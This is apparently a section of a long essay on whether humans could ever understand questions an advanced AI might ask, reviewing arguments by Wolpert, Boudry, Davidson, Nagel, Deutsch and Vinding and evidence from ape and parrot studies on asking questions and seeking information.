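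The tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, shows the difference. Nobody can picture one, but anyone can work out how many corners and edges it has. Slide a square sideways to sweep out a cube. The cube has the corners of the square in its old and new positions, so 2 × 4 = 8, and it has both sets of edges plus one more traced by each moving corner, so 2 × 4 + 4 = 12. Now slide the cube in a fourth direction:

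corners: 2 × 8 = 16

edges: 2 × 12 + 8 = 32

Boudry and colleagues use the tesseract to argue that people can represent things they cannot imagine. They add that metaphors can also improve the imagination, and that one metaphor can build on another. Isaac Newton explained a planet's orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it to planets in orbit. Rutherford's picture was wrong in important ways, but students still use it as a step toward a better one. After years of practice, physicists acquire a feel for quantum mechanics and can often tell that a result is wrong before calculating the right one.

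They also imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time, because they had evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. Human biology has changed little since then, yet people now understand curved space-time well enough to build satellite navigation that accounts for it. Boudry and colleagues infer that anyone who calls a question closed has to show that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring us closer to an answer. They expect that if human understanding has a limit, progress will get harder with each step rather than stop abruptly.

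This is a good answer to anyone who is certain that a particular mystery is closed to us, but it doesn't show that there are no closed questions. History records strange ideas that people eventually understood, but not ideas that nobody ever noticed they were missing, so we would expect a long record of success whether or not closed questions exist. Tools also require some ability in the user, and a chimpanzee could not do astronomy with a telescope. Both papers accept that closed questions may exist. Vlerick and Boudry say that they have refuted McGinn's argument, not the existence of closure, and the later paper grants that some theories may never be fully understood by anyone.

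That concession matters to the argument about AI. Suppose a machine produced a theory that made correct predictions but that nobody could understand. Boudry and colleagues would say that humans had access to that part of the world. But it is not clear that a person who can only read predictions off a screen has understood the question, and Urban would probably say that this is what he meant.

### The cost of a brain

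David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, considers the general possibility, leaving consciousness aside. Weight for weight, the brain uses more energy than any organ except the heart and liver, and both its structure and its methods of processing information seem designed to save energy. He argues that if thinking uses so much energy, natural selection should have given humans only as much mental ability as they needed to survive on the African savanna. If fully understanding reality requires a mental ability that neither helped on the savanna nor arose as a by-product of one that did, humans would not have it and could never fully understand reality.

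Boudry and colleagues mention the opposite argument, that we would never have evolved brains that use so much energy unless they made the world intelligible to us. Neither argument is strong. The optimistic one shows only that our ancestors understood the parts of the world that affected their survival. Wolpert assumes that some necessary ability was neither useful nor a by-product of something useful, which is close to what he needs to prove. He recognizes the difficulty himself, noting that avoiding lions did not require the ability to discover relativity either, yet Einstein had it.

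His explanation is that culture and technology have reinforced each other. People used what they knew to build better aids to thinking, then used those aids to learn more. But he doubts that this process has given us a new kind of mental ability. It may only have strengthened the ones we started with, in which case books and computers would let us go much further in the same directions but not in new ones. This is his best answer to Boudry and Vlerick, but he offers it only as a possibility and doesn't say how to tell a new kind of ability from a large improvement in an old one.

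### Laplace's rule applied to species

Wolpert also makes a statistical argument, which he calls "admittedly crude". He argues that every other species that has ever lived on Earth has lacked some of the mental abilities needed to fully apprehend physical reality, because none of its members could understand certain parts of human science and mathematics. Our own species is the only one we cannot classify. Given billions of species with the same deficiency, he says, a rule such as Laplace's law of succession makes it overwhelmingly likely that we have it too.

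Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next case will be like the earlier ones. Suppose that each species has the same unknown probability p of lacking the ability, and that before looking at any species we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. If we then examine n species and all n lack the ability, the probability that the next one lacks it is

∫₀¹ pⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

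For ten species this is 11/12, or about 92%. For a billion species, the chance that the next is an exception is about one in a billion.

We can test the argument on abilities that we know humans have. No other species has a language with grammar like ours, so after ten species the rule gives a probability of 11/12 that humans have no such language. It gives the same result for science, and with a billion species it makes it almost certain that humans have neither. Wolpert counts other species as deficient because they cannot understand human science, so if we apply the rule to his data and treat humans as the next case, we should expect that humans cannot understand human science.

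The rule fails because it applies only if we have no reason to think that the next case differs from the others, and we have very good reason to think that humans differ from other species. The species are also not independent samples, since they inherited much of their makeup from common ancestors.

Wolpert might say that the rule is the best we have for judging whether humans can apprehend all of reality, because nobody can check that, whereas we can check whether humans have language and reject the rule's answer when it is wrong. But a rule that gets two closely related abilities completely wrong deserves little trust on a third. If we count only species that already have science, there are none to count besides ours, so n is 0 and the rule gives ½, the value it gives when there is no evidence.

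Wolpert's companion argument avoids this problem. He says that, apart from mass extinctions, the range of mental abilities across all species has grown over evolutionary time. If it continues to grow, some future organisms will have abilities that no living species has. This is a reasonable guess, though we know very little about the minds of extinct animals. But as with bats and sonar, an ability we lack need not bring questions that we cannot follow.

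### Mathematics as strings of symbols

All human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite set. "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols, and a proof is a finite sequence of such strings. Wolpert finds it suspicious that sentences in ordinary language have the same form. Reality may happen to fit that form, or we may be unable to conceive of anything that doesn't, much as an ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might conclude that scent trails describe it well.

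Finite strings are too few in at least one precise sense. We could list them all, starting with the shortest, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can list all the real numbers (the points on a continuous line). So no notation can give every real number its own name. Mathematicians can still prove things about all the real numbers at once, and some have studied logics with infinitely long sentences. Wolpert replies that they do so in finite papers, which can only refer to these infinite objects, not contain them. He wonders what it would be like to use proofs that form a continuous curve instead of a list of steps, and admits that he doesn't really know what some of his further suggestions mean.

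If this limits people, it also limits today's AI, because a digital computer stores everything as finite strings of 0s and 1s, and a language model produces its answers one symbol at a time from a fixed list. A machine without this limit would have to compute in a way that no ordinary computer can.

The same is true of his examples from computer science. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A computer with an "oracle" that gave the answer could solve problems that no ordinary computer can, but it could not determine whether every machine with such an oracle will stop. Logicians can continue this hierarchy without end, and Wolpert concludes that however we improve our minds, there could be stronger ones above us. But an AI on an ordinary computer is on the bottom level of the hierarchy. People have also stated all these problems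 clearly, so they are questions humans can already ask but have not answered. Wolpert says they are not the kind of limit that interests him most.

### The paramecium

Wolpert is interested in things that we could not describe at all. A paramecium, which is a single-celled organism, cannot understand our questions about physics or even conceive of a question. Yet we think of questions and answers as indispensable for understanding the world. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality also requires other ideas, as basic as that of a question, that no human brain could ever form.

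He separates this from ordinary ignorance. Nobody will ever know how many cells there were in a dinosaur (he calls it Bob) that lived 90 million years ago where Wolpert's house now stands, but we have no trouble conceiving of the number. Write K for the things we cannot know and C for the things we cannot conceive of. We cannot know anything that we cannot conceive of, so everything in C is also in K. Bob's cells are in K but not in C, so C is the smaller set:

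C ⊊ K

This possibility does not quite fit among the four kinds of question. If we are missing something as basic as questions, a better mind that had it might not use it to ask anything. Asking whether an AI could answer questions that humans cannot yet ask would then be a little like asking whether humans can follow chemical trails that a paramecium cannot. We may be able to, but we came to understand chemistry by other means.

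Wolpert admits that we can prove neither that such ideas exist nor that they don't. He argues that the issue still matters, because things we cannot conceive of might affect us. For instance, a mind that had the missing ideas might be able to predict some events that we now call random. The paramecium is rather weak evidence, however. It has no concepts, so it shows only that a creature without concepts misses everything that requires them. For the comparison to hold, humans would have to be missing something as far beyond concepts as concepts are beyond swimming towards food, and only one step that large is known.

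### Whether an untranslatable thought makes sense

In 1974 the philosopher Donald Davidson raised a more basic doubt, about whether we can make sense of a set of concepts that is completely untranslatable into our own. We understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by saying in our own words what would make it true. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. If we could never do this for any of the sentences some beings supposedly used, Davidson argued, we would have no reason to call their noises a language and no clear idea of what it means to call the sentences true. By the same reasoning, if an AI produced only strings that no human could ever interpret, nobody would have grounds for calling them questions.

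Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere* by imagining people who permanently have the minds of nine-year-olds. They can talk and know a good deal about the world, but they will never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem about the limits of proof. If everyone were like this, one of them might take up philosophy and argue, as Davidson did, that it makes no sense to speak of truths that nobody could ever understand. He would be wrong, since general relativity would still be true. Nagel thinks that we could be in the same position relative to more capable beings.

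The example shows that Davidson's argument cannot rule out every closed question. It does not refute his argument against a wholly alien set of concepts, because adults and nine-year-olds share most of their language, and an adult can tell a child roughly what relativity is about. An AI that learned from human writing would also share a great deal with us. We could translate most of what it said, which would give us good reason to think the rest was meaningful too. Davidson doubted that even a partial failure of translation could clearly reveal different concepts, as opposed to different beliefs. That doubt is about how we could identify the strange concepts, and it leaves open whether a mind could have them.

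Nagel's people also come close to what Dennett asked for. One of them could ask why the Sun shines but never be able to follow the physics in the answer. Nagel assumes that their limit is permanent. A real nine-year-old usually learns more in time, and a society of Nagel's people, with writing and thousands of years to use it, might discover more than any of them could alone. Deutsch denies that anyone who can create explanations could have a permanent limit of this kind, so he would have to say that Nagel's people are either merely slow or unable to create explanations at all.

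### Asking our successors

Wolpert ends by suggesting that we ask someone else, such as whales, extraterrestrials, our genetically engineered descendants, or AI. He expects our successors to arrive within 50 to 100 years and to have mental abilities far beyond ours. He thinks the decisive step will come from many AIs interacting rather than from a single very powerful one.

His example is a "smart contract", an agreement written as a computer program that carries out its own terms. Since such contracts can contain any program, Turing's result implies that people have no general method for predicting what networks of AIs using them will do. This limit may be dangerous, but people can easily understand the question of what these programs will do. The AIs would have no general method for answering it either, as long as they ran on ordinary computers.

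Asking an AI whether there are things that humans can never conceive of seems more promising, because people could at least understand the answer "yes". But they could not confirm it by asking for an example. As with closed questions, any example they came to understand would not be something humans can never conceive of. If they did not understand the example, the AI might have explained it badly, or they might need more time.

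## The view that humans can understand anything that can be explained

David Deutsch, who helped found the field of quantum computing, argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that a person could understand any answer from an advanced AI, given enough time and enough paper or computer memory. If he is right, humans could eventually ask any question, and a more intelligent AI could only ask it sooner.

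Deutsch starts from a remark by the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that intelligent life might exist in forms we can't conceive of, and that some aspects of reality might be beyond the capacity of our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that this "cannot be so", and asks what Rees means by capacity.

If Rees means speed and memory, Deutsch argues, computers can supply whatever the brain lacks, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He quotes a saying he credits to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But Rees may mean that we would fail to understand some things even with unlimited speed and memory. Deutsch regards this as a claim that the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural. If we accept a realm that only superhumans can understand, he says, we might as well have kept the myth of Persephone,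 the Greek goddess whose yearly stay in the underworld was supposed to bring winter.

His claim about speed and memory relies on an established result about computers, but his answer to the other possibility relies on his own theory of explanation and is much easier to doubt.

### One machine that can run any program

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. Devices with different tables could do different tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting names. Turing showed that a single device, called a universal machine, could do the work of all of them. Someone writes another device's table on the universal machine's tape, and the machine looks up each rule and carries it out. Apart from its limited memory, a phone is also a universal machine, so it needs no special parts to play chess or translate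 French.

People can also follow a table of rules. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast episode, Deutsch points out that a person could imitate a universal machine by mental arithmetic, so the brain must be at least as powerful as one. He adds that it can't be more powerful, because no kind of computer is. Wolpert's machines with oracles would be more powerful, but nobody knows how to build them. Quantum computers are much faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer could eventually compute anything they can.

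In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considers the objection that extraterrestrials could have a special brain part that humans lack. He replies that electrical signals and chemicals would connect this part to the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could do the same job by computing which signals to send. For example, a person born without the part of the brain needed for love could love once they had the device. Presumably a similar device could let people with amusia recognize tunes.

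This view assumes that a computer could simulate whatever a brain does. Deutsch concedes to Patel that nobody can prove this until someone does it or produces a design they can prove will work.

### From computing to explaining

A laptop is universal in Turing's sense but doesn't understand quantum theory. Deutsch agrees that universal hardware is not enough for understanding. He told Sana that a brain, a chess engine and a language model are equal as hardware and only their programs differ. He thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, though he says it would be highly immoral to try. So Turing's result can't explain what separates humans from chimpanzees.

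Deutsch therefore makes the stronger claim that humans are universal explainers. He thinks the human program can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. For him, a good explanation accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary, meaning that its details can't be changed without spoiling it. *Book Review*, an online summary of his book, gives as a counterexample the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. The theory is testable, but it doesn't explain why the dose is one kilogram and not two. People find better explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, and Deutsch thinks they can do this with any subject.

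One reason Deutsch gives for this view is that other systems have become universal in a single jump. According to *Book Review*, the ancient Greeks' numerals could not express numbers beyond a certain size. Ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number, so no later system can express more of them. Deutsch believes human thought made the same kind of jump.

But the same ten digits can't express the square root of two exactly without further notation. A system can be universal for whole numbers and still fail for others, and someone who had only counted sheep would not notice the gap. Human thought could similarly be universal for everything we have come across so far. In his chapter on AI, Deutsch grants that there might be levels of universality short of a universal explainer, and says he only "tentatively" assumes that there aren't.

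Patel raised a similar possibility. He described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, apparently testing a theory about how doors work. If a cat can have limited creativity, humans might have a larger but still limited sort. Deutsch answered that animals inherit very sophisticated programs for coping with places they have never seen, and that the same program would make another animal do the same thing in the same situation. People, unlike wolves, can tell a story round a campfire about a wolf that nearly ate them. Deutsch may well be right about the cat, but his answer doesn't show that limited creativity is impossible.

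Deutsch's other reason is that nobody has explained why human understanding should have a limit. He told Patel that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. Logicians have done this for undecidable statements, which no proof can settle. Without an explanation, he says, people could call anything impossible, and the claim deserves no more attention than the theory that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago. He also doesn't think undecidability would stop us from understanding physics. If the laws of nature contained a function whose values nobody could compute, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties.

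This is a reasonable answer to someone who merely asserts that we must have limits. McGinn, however, offered an account of why people could not form the concept that would explain consciousness. His account is doubtful, but it can be criticized in the way Deutsch recommends, and it involves nothing supernatural.

The comparison with Persephone is also unfair to Rees, who said that we might be unable to understand parts of reality, not that those parts have no explanation. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but that does not make it supernatural. Deutsch can get from "humans could never understand it" to "it has no explanation" only by assuming that humans are universal explainers, which is the point in dispute.

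Deutsch has a more general argument that might fill the gap. He says that for any physical change, either the laws of nature forbid it or people could bring it about with the right knowledge. If the laws allowed a change that no amount of knowledge could produce, that failure would be a regularity in nature. He says every regularity has an explanation, so this one would be a law of nature or follow from one, and the laws would have forbidden the change after all.

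Coming to understand a question is presumably a physical change in someone's brain, so if the laws of nature allow that change, the right knowledge could bring it about. But that might be knowledge of how to rebuild the brain. The laws of nature might also prevent a brain of ordinary size from taking in a very large explanation in an ordinary lifetime. Deutsch accepts that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong, so we have to judge it by its arguments. These support universal computation far better than they support the claim that humans can understand anything that can be explained.

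### Following every step without understanding

Strictly speaking, a universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. Deutsch answers that people can add memory as they need it. When Patel asked whether the amount of matter in the universe might set a final limit, Deutsch said it might, but that this would differ from a limit in human hardware. A limit set by the amount of matter would also apply to an AI, so the brain's finite size does not by itself refute his view. The harder problem is to say who understands an explanation when most of the work happens outside the brain.

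Suppose an AI settles a question in 10¹⁵ simple steps, and a person wants to follow them all with pencil and paper. There are about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. At one step a second, with no sleep, the work would take

10¹⁵ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷ years

or about 32 million years. A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish in under twelve days. At the end of those twelve days the person would have the result, but might have no more idea of why it is true than before.

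The philosopher John Searle made much the same point in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following written rules. The person doesn't understand the answers, however good they are. Some of Searle's critics reply that the person and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but even if they do, the person alone still doesn't.

Deutsch told Sana that adding 357 and 753 in his head is "mindless". But mental arithmetic was his evidence that the brain is universal, so that evidence shows only an ability that, by his own account, requires no understanding. *Book Review* also quotes him as writing that "prediction is not, and cannot be, the purpose of science." By this standard, a computer that gave us only correct answers would not have helped us understand anything.

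Deutsch's best defence is that an explanation is usually far shorter than the calculations it covers. Euclid's proof shows in a few lines that there are infinitely many primes, so nobody has to examine every whole number. Similarly, people would not need to work through the AI's 10¹⁵ steps if someone found the idea behind them. If there is no such idea, the AI has no explanation either, and Deutsch's claim covers only things that can be explained.

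The remaining case is an idea with so many interacting parts that nobody can keep them all in mind. Bostrom thought that roughly this kind of problem would require quality superintelligence. A person can write the parts down, but still has to read them a few at a time.

Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search an unsorted list of a million items in about a thousand steps. Deutsch told Sana that he can work through it line by line and prove that it works, but has no intuition of why it does. Other physicists may well have one, since textbooks picture each step as a small rotation towards the right answer, so the algorithm is not an example of a closed question. But it does show that a founder of quantum computing can check every line of a short algorithm without feeling that he understands the whole. If only a machine has checked a proof, people may not even have read it.

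One remedy would be to add the extra memory to the brain, so that a person could think with it directly. Patel doubted, without elaborating, that this would be easy. Adding memory would also change who is doing the understanding. The enlarged person might grasp the AI's idea and still be unable to explain it to anyone with an ordinary brain. Similarly, Deutsch thinks that a surgeon with enough skill could turn an ape into something that understands quantum theory, but nobody would conclude from this that apes can understand it now.

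Deutsch would answer that the ape needs a new program, whereas a human needs only more hardware. That is a real difference if the human program is already universal. But people can't test whether it is by wiping their brains and loading a different one. If we have inborn habits of thought like the ones Chomsky describes, they might shape every guess we make, however much memory we add. Deutsch told Patel that inborn software is only what we start with and can change. People overrule some of it, for instance when they accept that a solid table is mostly empty space, but this is weak evidence that they could overrule all of it.

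Deutsch and Bostrom disagree less than it seems, because Bostrom wrote only about the "current edition" of mortals, while Deutsch's claim also covers future humans with whatever equipment they have added.

### Why some people learn so much less

If every human is a universal explainer, we might expect people to differ less than they do. Patel raised this objection with Deutsch, citing a survey of adult literacy in the United States. He said that between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people can't do tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, let alone invent it.

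Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage that limits what they can learn, but that a group this large must differ in software. He compared the group to Brett Hall, who says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to learn. In his view, someone who can't read a driving licence is in a similar position, except that they would also have to learn much of an unfamiliar culture.

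Patel found it odd that people would choose to do badly on tests and to take jobs with lower pay. He also said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8. Genes that affect the brain would explain this well. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that the twins share, and that this could affect their scores. The effect might depend on how well people treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, in some sense of "well" that nobody has yet discovered.

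He offered this only as a possibility. But an unknown trait that causes unknown treatment is very easy to vary, which makes it a bad explanation by his own standard. The genetic account is harder to vary, at least for the twins.

His theory does not need the suggestion, however. A slow computer and a fast one are both universal, so people could inherit large differences in how fast they learn and still be able to learn the same things eventually. Patel's survey does not give an example of a closed question either, since some people do learn quantum computing. But it does show that being able to learn something in principle may be of little use to an actual person, who has only a few decades to learn and usually a job as well.

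### A step that cannot happen twice

Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* also argues against the comparison with chimpanzees, but without claiming that anyone is a universal explainer. Vinding argues that humans have two things chimpanzees lack entirely. The first is symbolic language, which lets people represent complex ideas and teach them to others. The second is technology that each generation improves and passes on.

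Magnus Vinding thinks the difference in individual ability between humans and other animals is less one-sided than people assume. He says chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and beat them at some video games. Humans are distinctive because they can learn language, rely heavily on learning from one another, and cooperate so much within their groups. Over thousands of years, these traits produced libraries, telescopes and physics. Early humans presumably could have learned physics, but they had nobody to teach them.

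He then argues that nobody can repeat these steps. Once a species has gone from having no physics to predicting the motion of the planets, it can only make the predictions more accurate. Biologists can discover evolution by natural selection only once. An AI could improve on our theories, but the improvement would probably matter less than the change from having no theories to having them. If so, the AI's lead over us would not be much like our lead over chimpanzees.

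The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, similarly thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought, which humans are capable of. The writer Ramez Naam applies the idea to a "Matrioshka brain", an imaginary computer built around a star to use all the star's energy. He says he could use physics to work out the limits on its computing, and game theory to describe how different parts of it would compete.

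But this would tell him very little about what the computer was thinking. Someone who knows the length of a library's shelves can estimate how many books it holds without having read any of them. Hanson and Naam give good reasons to think we could understand what sort of thing a superior mind is, but a further argument is needed to show that we could understand its questions.

Vinding is right that a species can acquire language for the first time only once. (Apes have learned some symbols from human trainers, so a species may have some capacity for language before acquiring it, but no ape has used those symbols to build a science.) But this doesn't show that language was the last step of its kind. As Wolpert suggests, we might be missing something just as basic. Vinding's claim that current theories explain most of the phenomena around us does little to rule this out, because it covers only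 phenomena people have noticed.

Deutsch's argument does strengthen the reply that chimpanzees cannot understand the skyscraper because they lack language. If so, their failure is little evidence about what a creature with language can understand. This conclusion is more modest than Deutsch's own and requires far fewer assumptions.

Vinding adds evidence from chess against the idea that all humans are crowded near the bottom of a scale of intelligence. On the usual rating scale, a beginner scores around 300. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest rating of any human, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600. So the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. But chess has a definite limit, since nobody can do better than perfect play, and as far as anyone knows there is no such limit on the questions a mind could ask. Vinding also says that chess does not reflect every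 ability that matters.

### Asking first

Deutsch means his claim to cover thinking of new questions as well as understanding them. He describes knowledge as growing by moving from problems to better problems, so finding the next question is part of that growth. He also thinks that understanding an explanation is a creative act. He told Sana that nobody can pour knowledge into another person. The listener has to guess what the speaker means from the speaker's words and behaviour, which is why everyone ends up with a slightly different version of their native language. If understanding someone else's idea takes the ability to guess at new ones, any mind that can understand a question has the ability to think of its own.

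By Deutsch's own account, a universal explainer can go a very long time without asking a question it is able to ask. He believes that our ancestors had the creativity of universal explainers for hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps two million. He thinks it evolved because it helped people pick up the customs of their group. They could have wondered how to build a better campfire, and occasionally they did, but progress was extremely slow.

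An AI might therefore ask many questions before any human thought of them, even if Deutsch is right about everything else. He expects this advantage to be limited. A fast AI would have a fast computer, he says, and a human can have one too. Some work also can't be hurried. An astronomer who has to wait three years for data from a satellite won't get it sooner by thinking faster. Pure mathematicians don't have to wait for data, so he expects extra speed to help them most.

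The hosts asked whether a billion copies of Deutsch would greatly benefit humanity. He thought two might be an advantage, but that exact copies would compete for the same work, because people are valuable for their differences. His point is about economics, but it also applies to questions, since identical minds would tend to think of the same ones. The objection is weaker against a large group of AIs with different training and interests.

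### What Deutsch says about AI

Deutsch distinguishes today's AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program capable of every kind of thinking that humans can do. He told Sana that language models are very useful and that they help him write perhaps twice as fast. But he thinks they are moving in "almost the opposite" direction from AGI. His view predates the latest models. The summary of an earlier talk, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the claims that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that AGIs would be people.

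In his view, neither kind of machine would leave us with questions we could never follow. Current systems do not create explanations. An AGI would, but it would be a person, able to understand the same range of things as any other person. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he writes that artificial scientists will never "wield concepts or arguments that humans are inherently incapable of understanding".

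Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder reports in *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that Deutsch would accept this as convincing evidence of general intelligence. He said human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", whereas turning a given prompt into an output is mechanical.

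This standard differs from the one he gave Sana, when he said that the sign of AGI would be found in a theory explaining how general intelligence works, not in the machine. It is also hard to apply, because a language model trained on many scientists' accounts of how they chose their problems could write a convincing one whether or not it was true. To find out whether the model had chosen the problem, someone would have to look at what it was doing before anyone asked it for an account.

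## What apes and other animals can and cannot ask

Urban, Bostrom and Deutsch disagree about what people could understand, but all three assume that chimpanzees cannot ask most of the questions that people ask. Quite a few experiments bear on this assumption. Researchers have been teaching apes signs and symbols since the 1960s, and have also tested what apes do when they lack a piece of information.

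### Whether an ape has ever asked anything

*Apes Do Not Ask Questions*, an anonymous forum post, gives the popular version of the claim, that scientists have been signing with apes for decades and no ape has ever asked a question. The claim draws heavily on a 2006 book about the origins of choral singing by Joseph Jordania, an ethnomusicologist who relied on published reports by people who had trained apes. Holbo (2016), in *Distributed Disconfirmation*, quotes the relevant pages and invites readers to refute them.

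Jordania's best evidence concerns Sarah, a chimpanzee to whom Ann and David Premack taught a language of coloured plastic pieces. In a 1983 book, the Premacks wrote that Sarah understood questions but never asked any. A child will delay a departing adult by asking where the adult is going and when they will be back, but Sarah never did. She sometimes took the trainers' plastic words, laid out questions they had asked her, and answered them.

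But the earlier *Teaching Language to an Ape* (Premack and Premack, 1972) describes how Sarah learned the question mark. A trainer would put a piece of plastic that stood for the question mark between two cups, and Sarah had to replace it with the word for "same" or the word for "different". So she learned the question mark as a gap to fill. The Premacks thought a chimpanzee might ask a question if something expected went missing. If her food did not arrive at the usual time, for instance, Sarah might write "My food is ?". They never tried this, because teaching her to answer suited their purposes better. A pupil who had seen question marks only on exam papers might not think to write one either, so Sarah's record is weak evidence that she was unable to ask.

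The chimpanzees Washoe and Nim had signs for question words such as "who", "what" and "where", and Nim gave sensible answers to questions that contained them. But Jordania found no report of either using the signs to ask a question, although Washoe's trainers had hoped she would. He also found no claim that the bonobos Kanzi and Panbanisha asked questions. One of Holbo's commenters argues that the absence of such claims is informative, because these projects set out to show that apes could learn grammar, and a question from an ape would have been a success worth publishing.

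One project did publish something close to it. Lana, a young chimpanzee, made sentences in an artificial language called Yerkish by pressing keys on a keyboard, and a computer recorded them. Ernst von Glasersfeld, who helped design the language, includes an exchange from 6 May 1974 in *The Yerkish Language* (1975). Lana had just learned the symbols for a bowl and a can. Her trainer, Tim Gill, let her watch him put a sweet into a cardboard box, for which she had no symbol. She asked him twice for the can and then twice for the bowl, but both were empty. Before he could reply to the last request, she asked him to "give Lana name-of this". Gill gave her the symbol for a box, and she asked for the box by name, opened it and ate the sweet. Nobody had planned for her to combine "give" with "name-of", and the grammar made no provision for it.

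Holbo distinguishes asking someone to do something from asking someone to tell you something. Cats constantly do the first. Lana's sentence looks like the first, but she wanted a word from Gill. This is a single exchange, and she may have been trying key combinations until one worked, though she used the new name correctly as soon as she had it. Still, it makes the claim that apes never ask questions look too strong.

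Jordania did not mention this exchange. The only candidate he knew of was another sentence of Lana's, "?You move food into room?", from when her food machine had broken down. He thought it odd that an ape would question a machine and never a person. But in the log, Lana also begins ordinary requests for cans and bowls with a question mark, so this was probably a request too.

Alex, a grey parrot, is the other exception usually cited. Irene Pepperberg, the psychologist who trained him, writes in a 2008 memoir that he looked into a mirror and asked a student, "What color?" The student told him he was grey, and after a few repetitions he learned the word. This is only an anecdote, and Alex may have been repeating a question his trainers had asked him about many objects. Nobody designed a test to find out. If he did mean it as a question, a parrot asked something that Sarah, Washoe and Nim apparently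 did not, which would count against ranking minds by how closely related they are to us.

Kanzi has been the subject of a proper experiment, but on an ability other than asking questions. World Socialist Web Site (2026) describes a paper in *Science* in which he took part in three experiments with pretend objects. He could tell them from real ones, which suggests that he could keep in mind something that was not there. Wondering who built a skyscraper also requires thinking about people who are no longer there, and at least one ape seems able to think beyond what is in front of him. Kanzi grew up among researchers and keyboards, so we can't assume that other bonobos would have this ability.

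### Looking for a missing fact

An animal can look for information without asking anyone. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of two opaque tubes and let chimpanzees and orangutans choose one. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, apes that had watched the food go in chose almost immediately, while apes that had not watched made the effort to bend down and look through the tubes first. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes a similar, older test with Sarah. She could peek into one of two containers before choosing, and she tended to do so when she was unsure which held the better reward.

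The apes' behavior suggests that they knew that they did not know, though they might only have been following a rule such as "if you see food, take it, and if you don't, look around". In a later study, Call varied how hard it was to look and how good the food was. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* reports that apes looked more often when looking was easy and the food was valuable. The rule explains neither result. Another simple explanation is that the urge to grab the food competes with the urge to look, but then better food should make an ape that knows where the food is grab it sooner instead of checking first.

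Apes also look for things they can't eat, such as tools. In *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes*, they searched more when a tool was completely hidden than when part of it showed. *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools* describes a chimpanzee, Sherman, who chose a location where he had seen no food, apparently because he had ruled out the alternative. In earlier tests, the chimpanzees in that study had gathered information selectively when someone asked them to name a hidden food. A habit of foraging doesn't easily explain all of these results.

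Still, an animal may be uncertain without knowing what information it lacks. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which the animal must search only when it lacks information. It must also search in a way that suits the particular fact it lacks, whereas an animal that is merely uneasy would look anywhere.

Suppose apes pass even that test. In the tube experiment, the possible answers are already laid out in front of the ape:

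{left tube, right tube}

An ape can find out which of two places holds food by looking. It also has good reason to presuppose that one of them does, since there was food last time. A question about why something happened usually comes without a list of possible answers. To ask why a tower leans, a person has to suppose that something makes it lean, but they may not be able to see the cause and may not yet have thought of it (soft ground, for example).

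A 2001 experiment by Daniel Povinelli and Sarah Dunphy-Lelii comes closer to this. Chimpanzees and young children learned to stand blocks on end. The experimenters then gave them a block that looked normal but would not stay up. Many of the children felt or looked at the underside of the block, as if to find out what was wrong with it. The chimpanzees tried again to stand it up but did not inspect it as the children had. Perhaps they cared less about the block, and a few captive chimpanzees can't represent the whole species. But they had every opportunity to look for a cause, and the task required no language.

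Chimpanzees do better at weighing evidence about possibilities they already have in mind. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes experiments in which chimpanzees chose where they thought food was, then received information that undermined the evidence for their choice. They were significantly more likely to change their minds than when the evidence still held. So an animal without language can notice that it had a poor reason for a belief. That is a large part of what people do when they question something, though in these experiments humans supplied both the possibilities and the new evidence.

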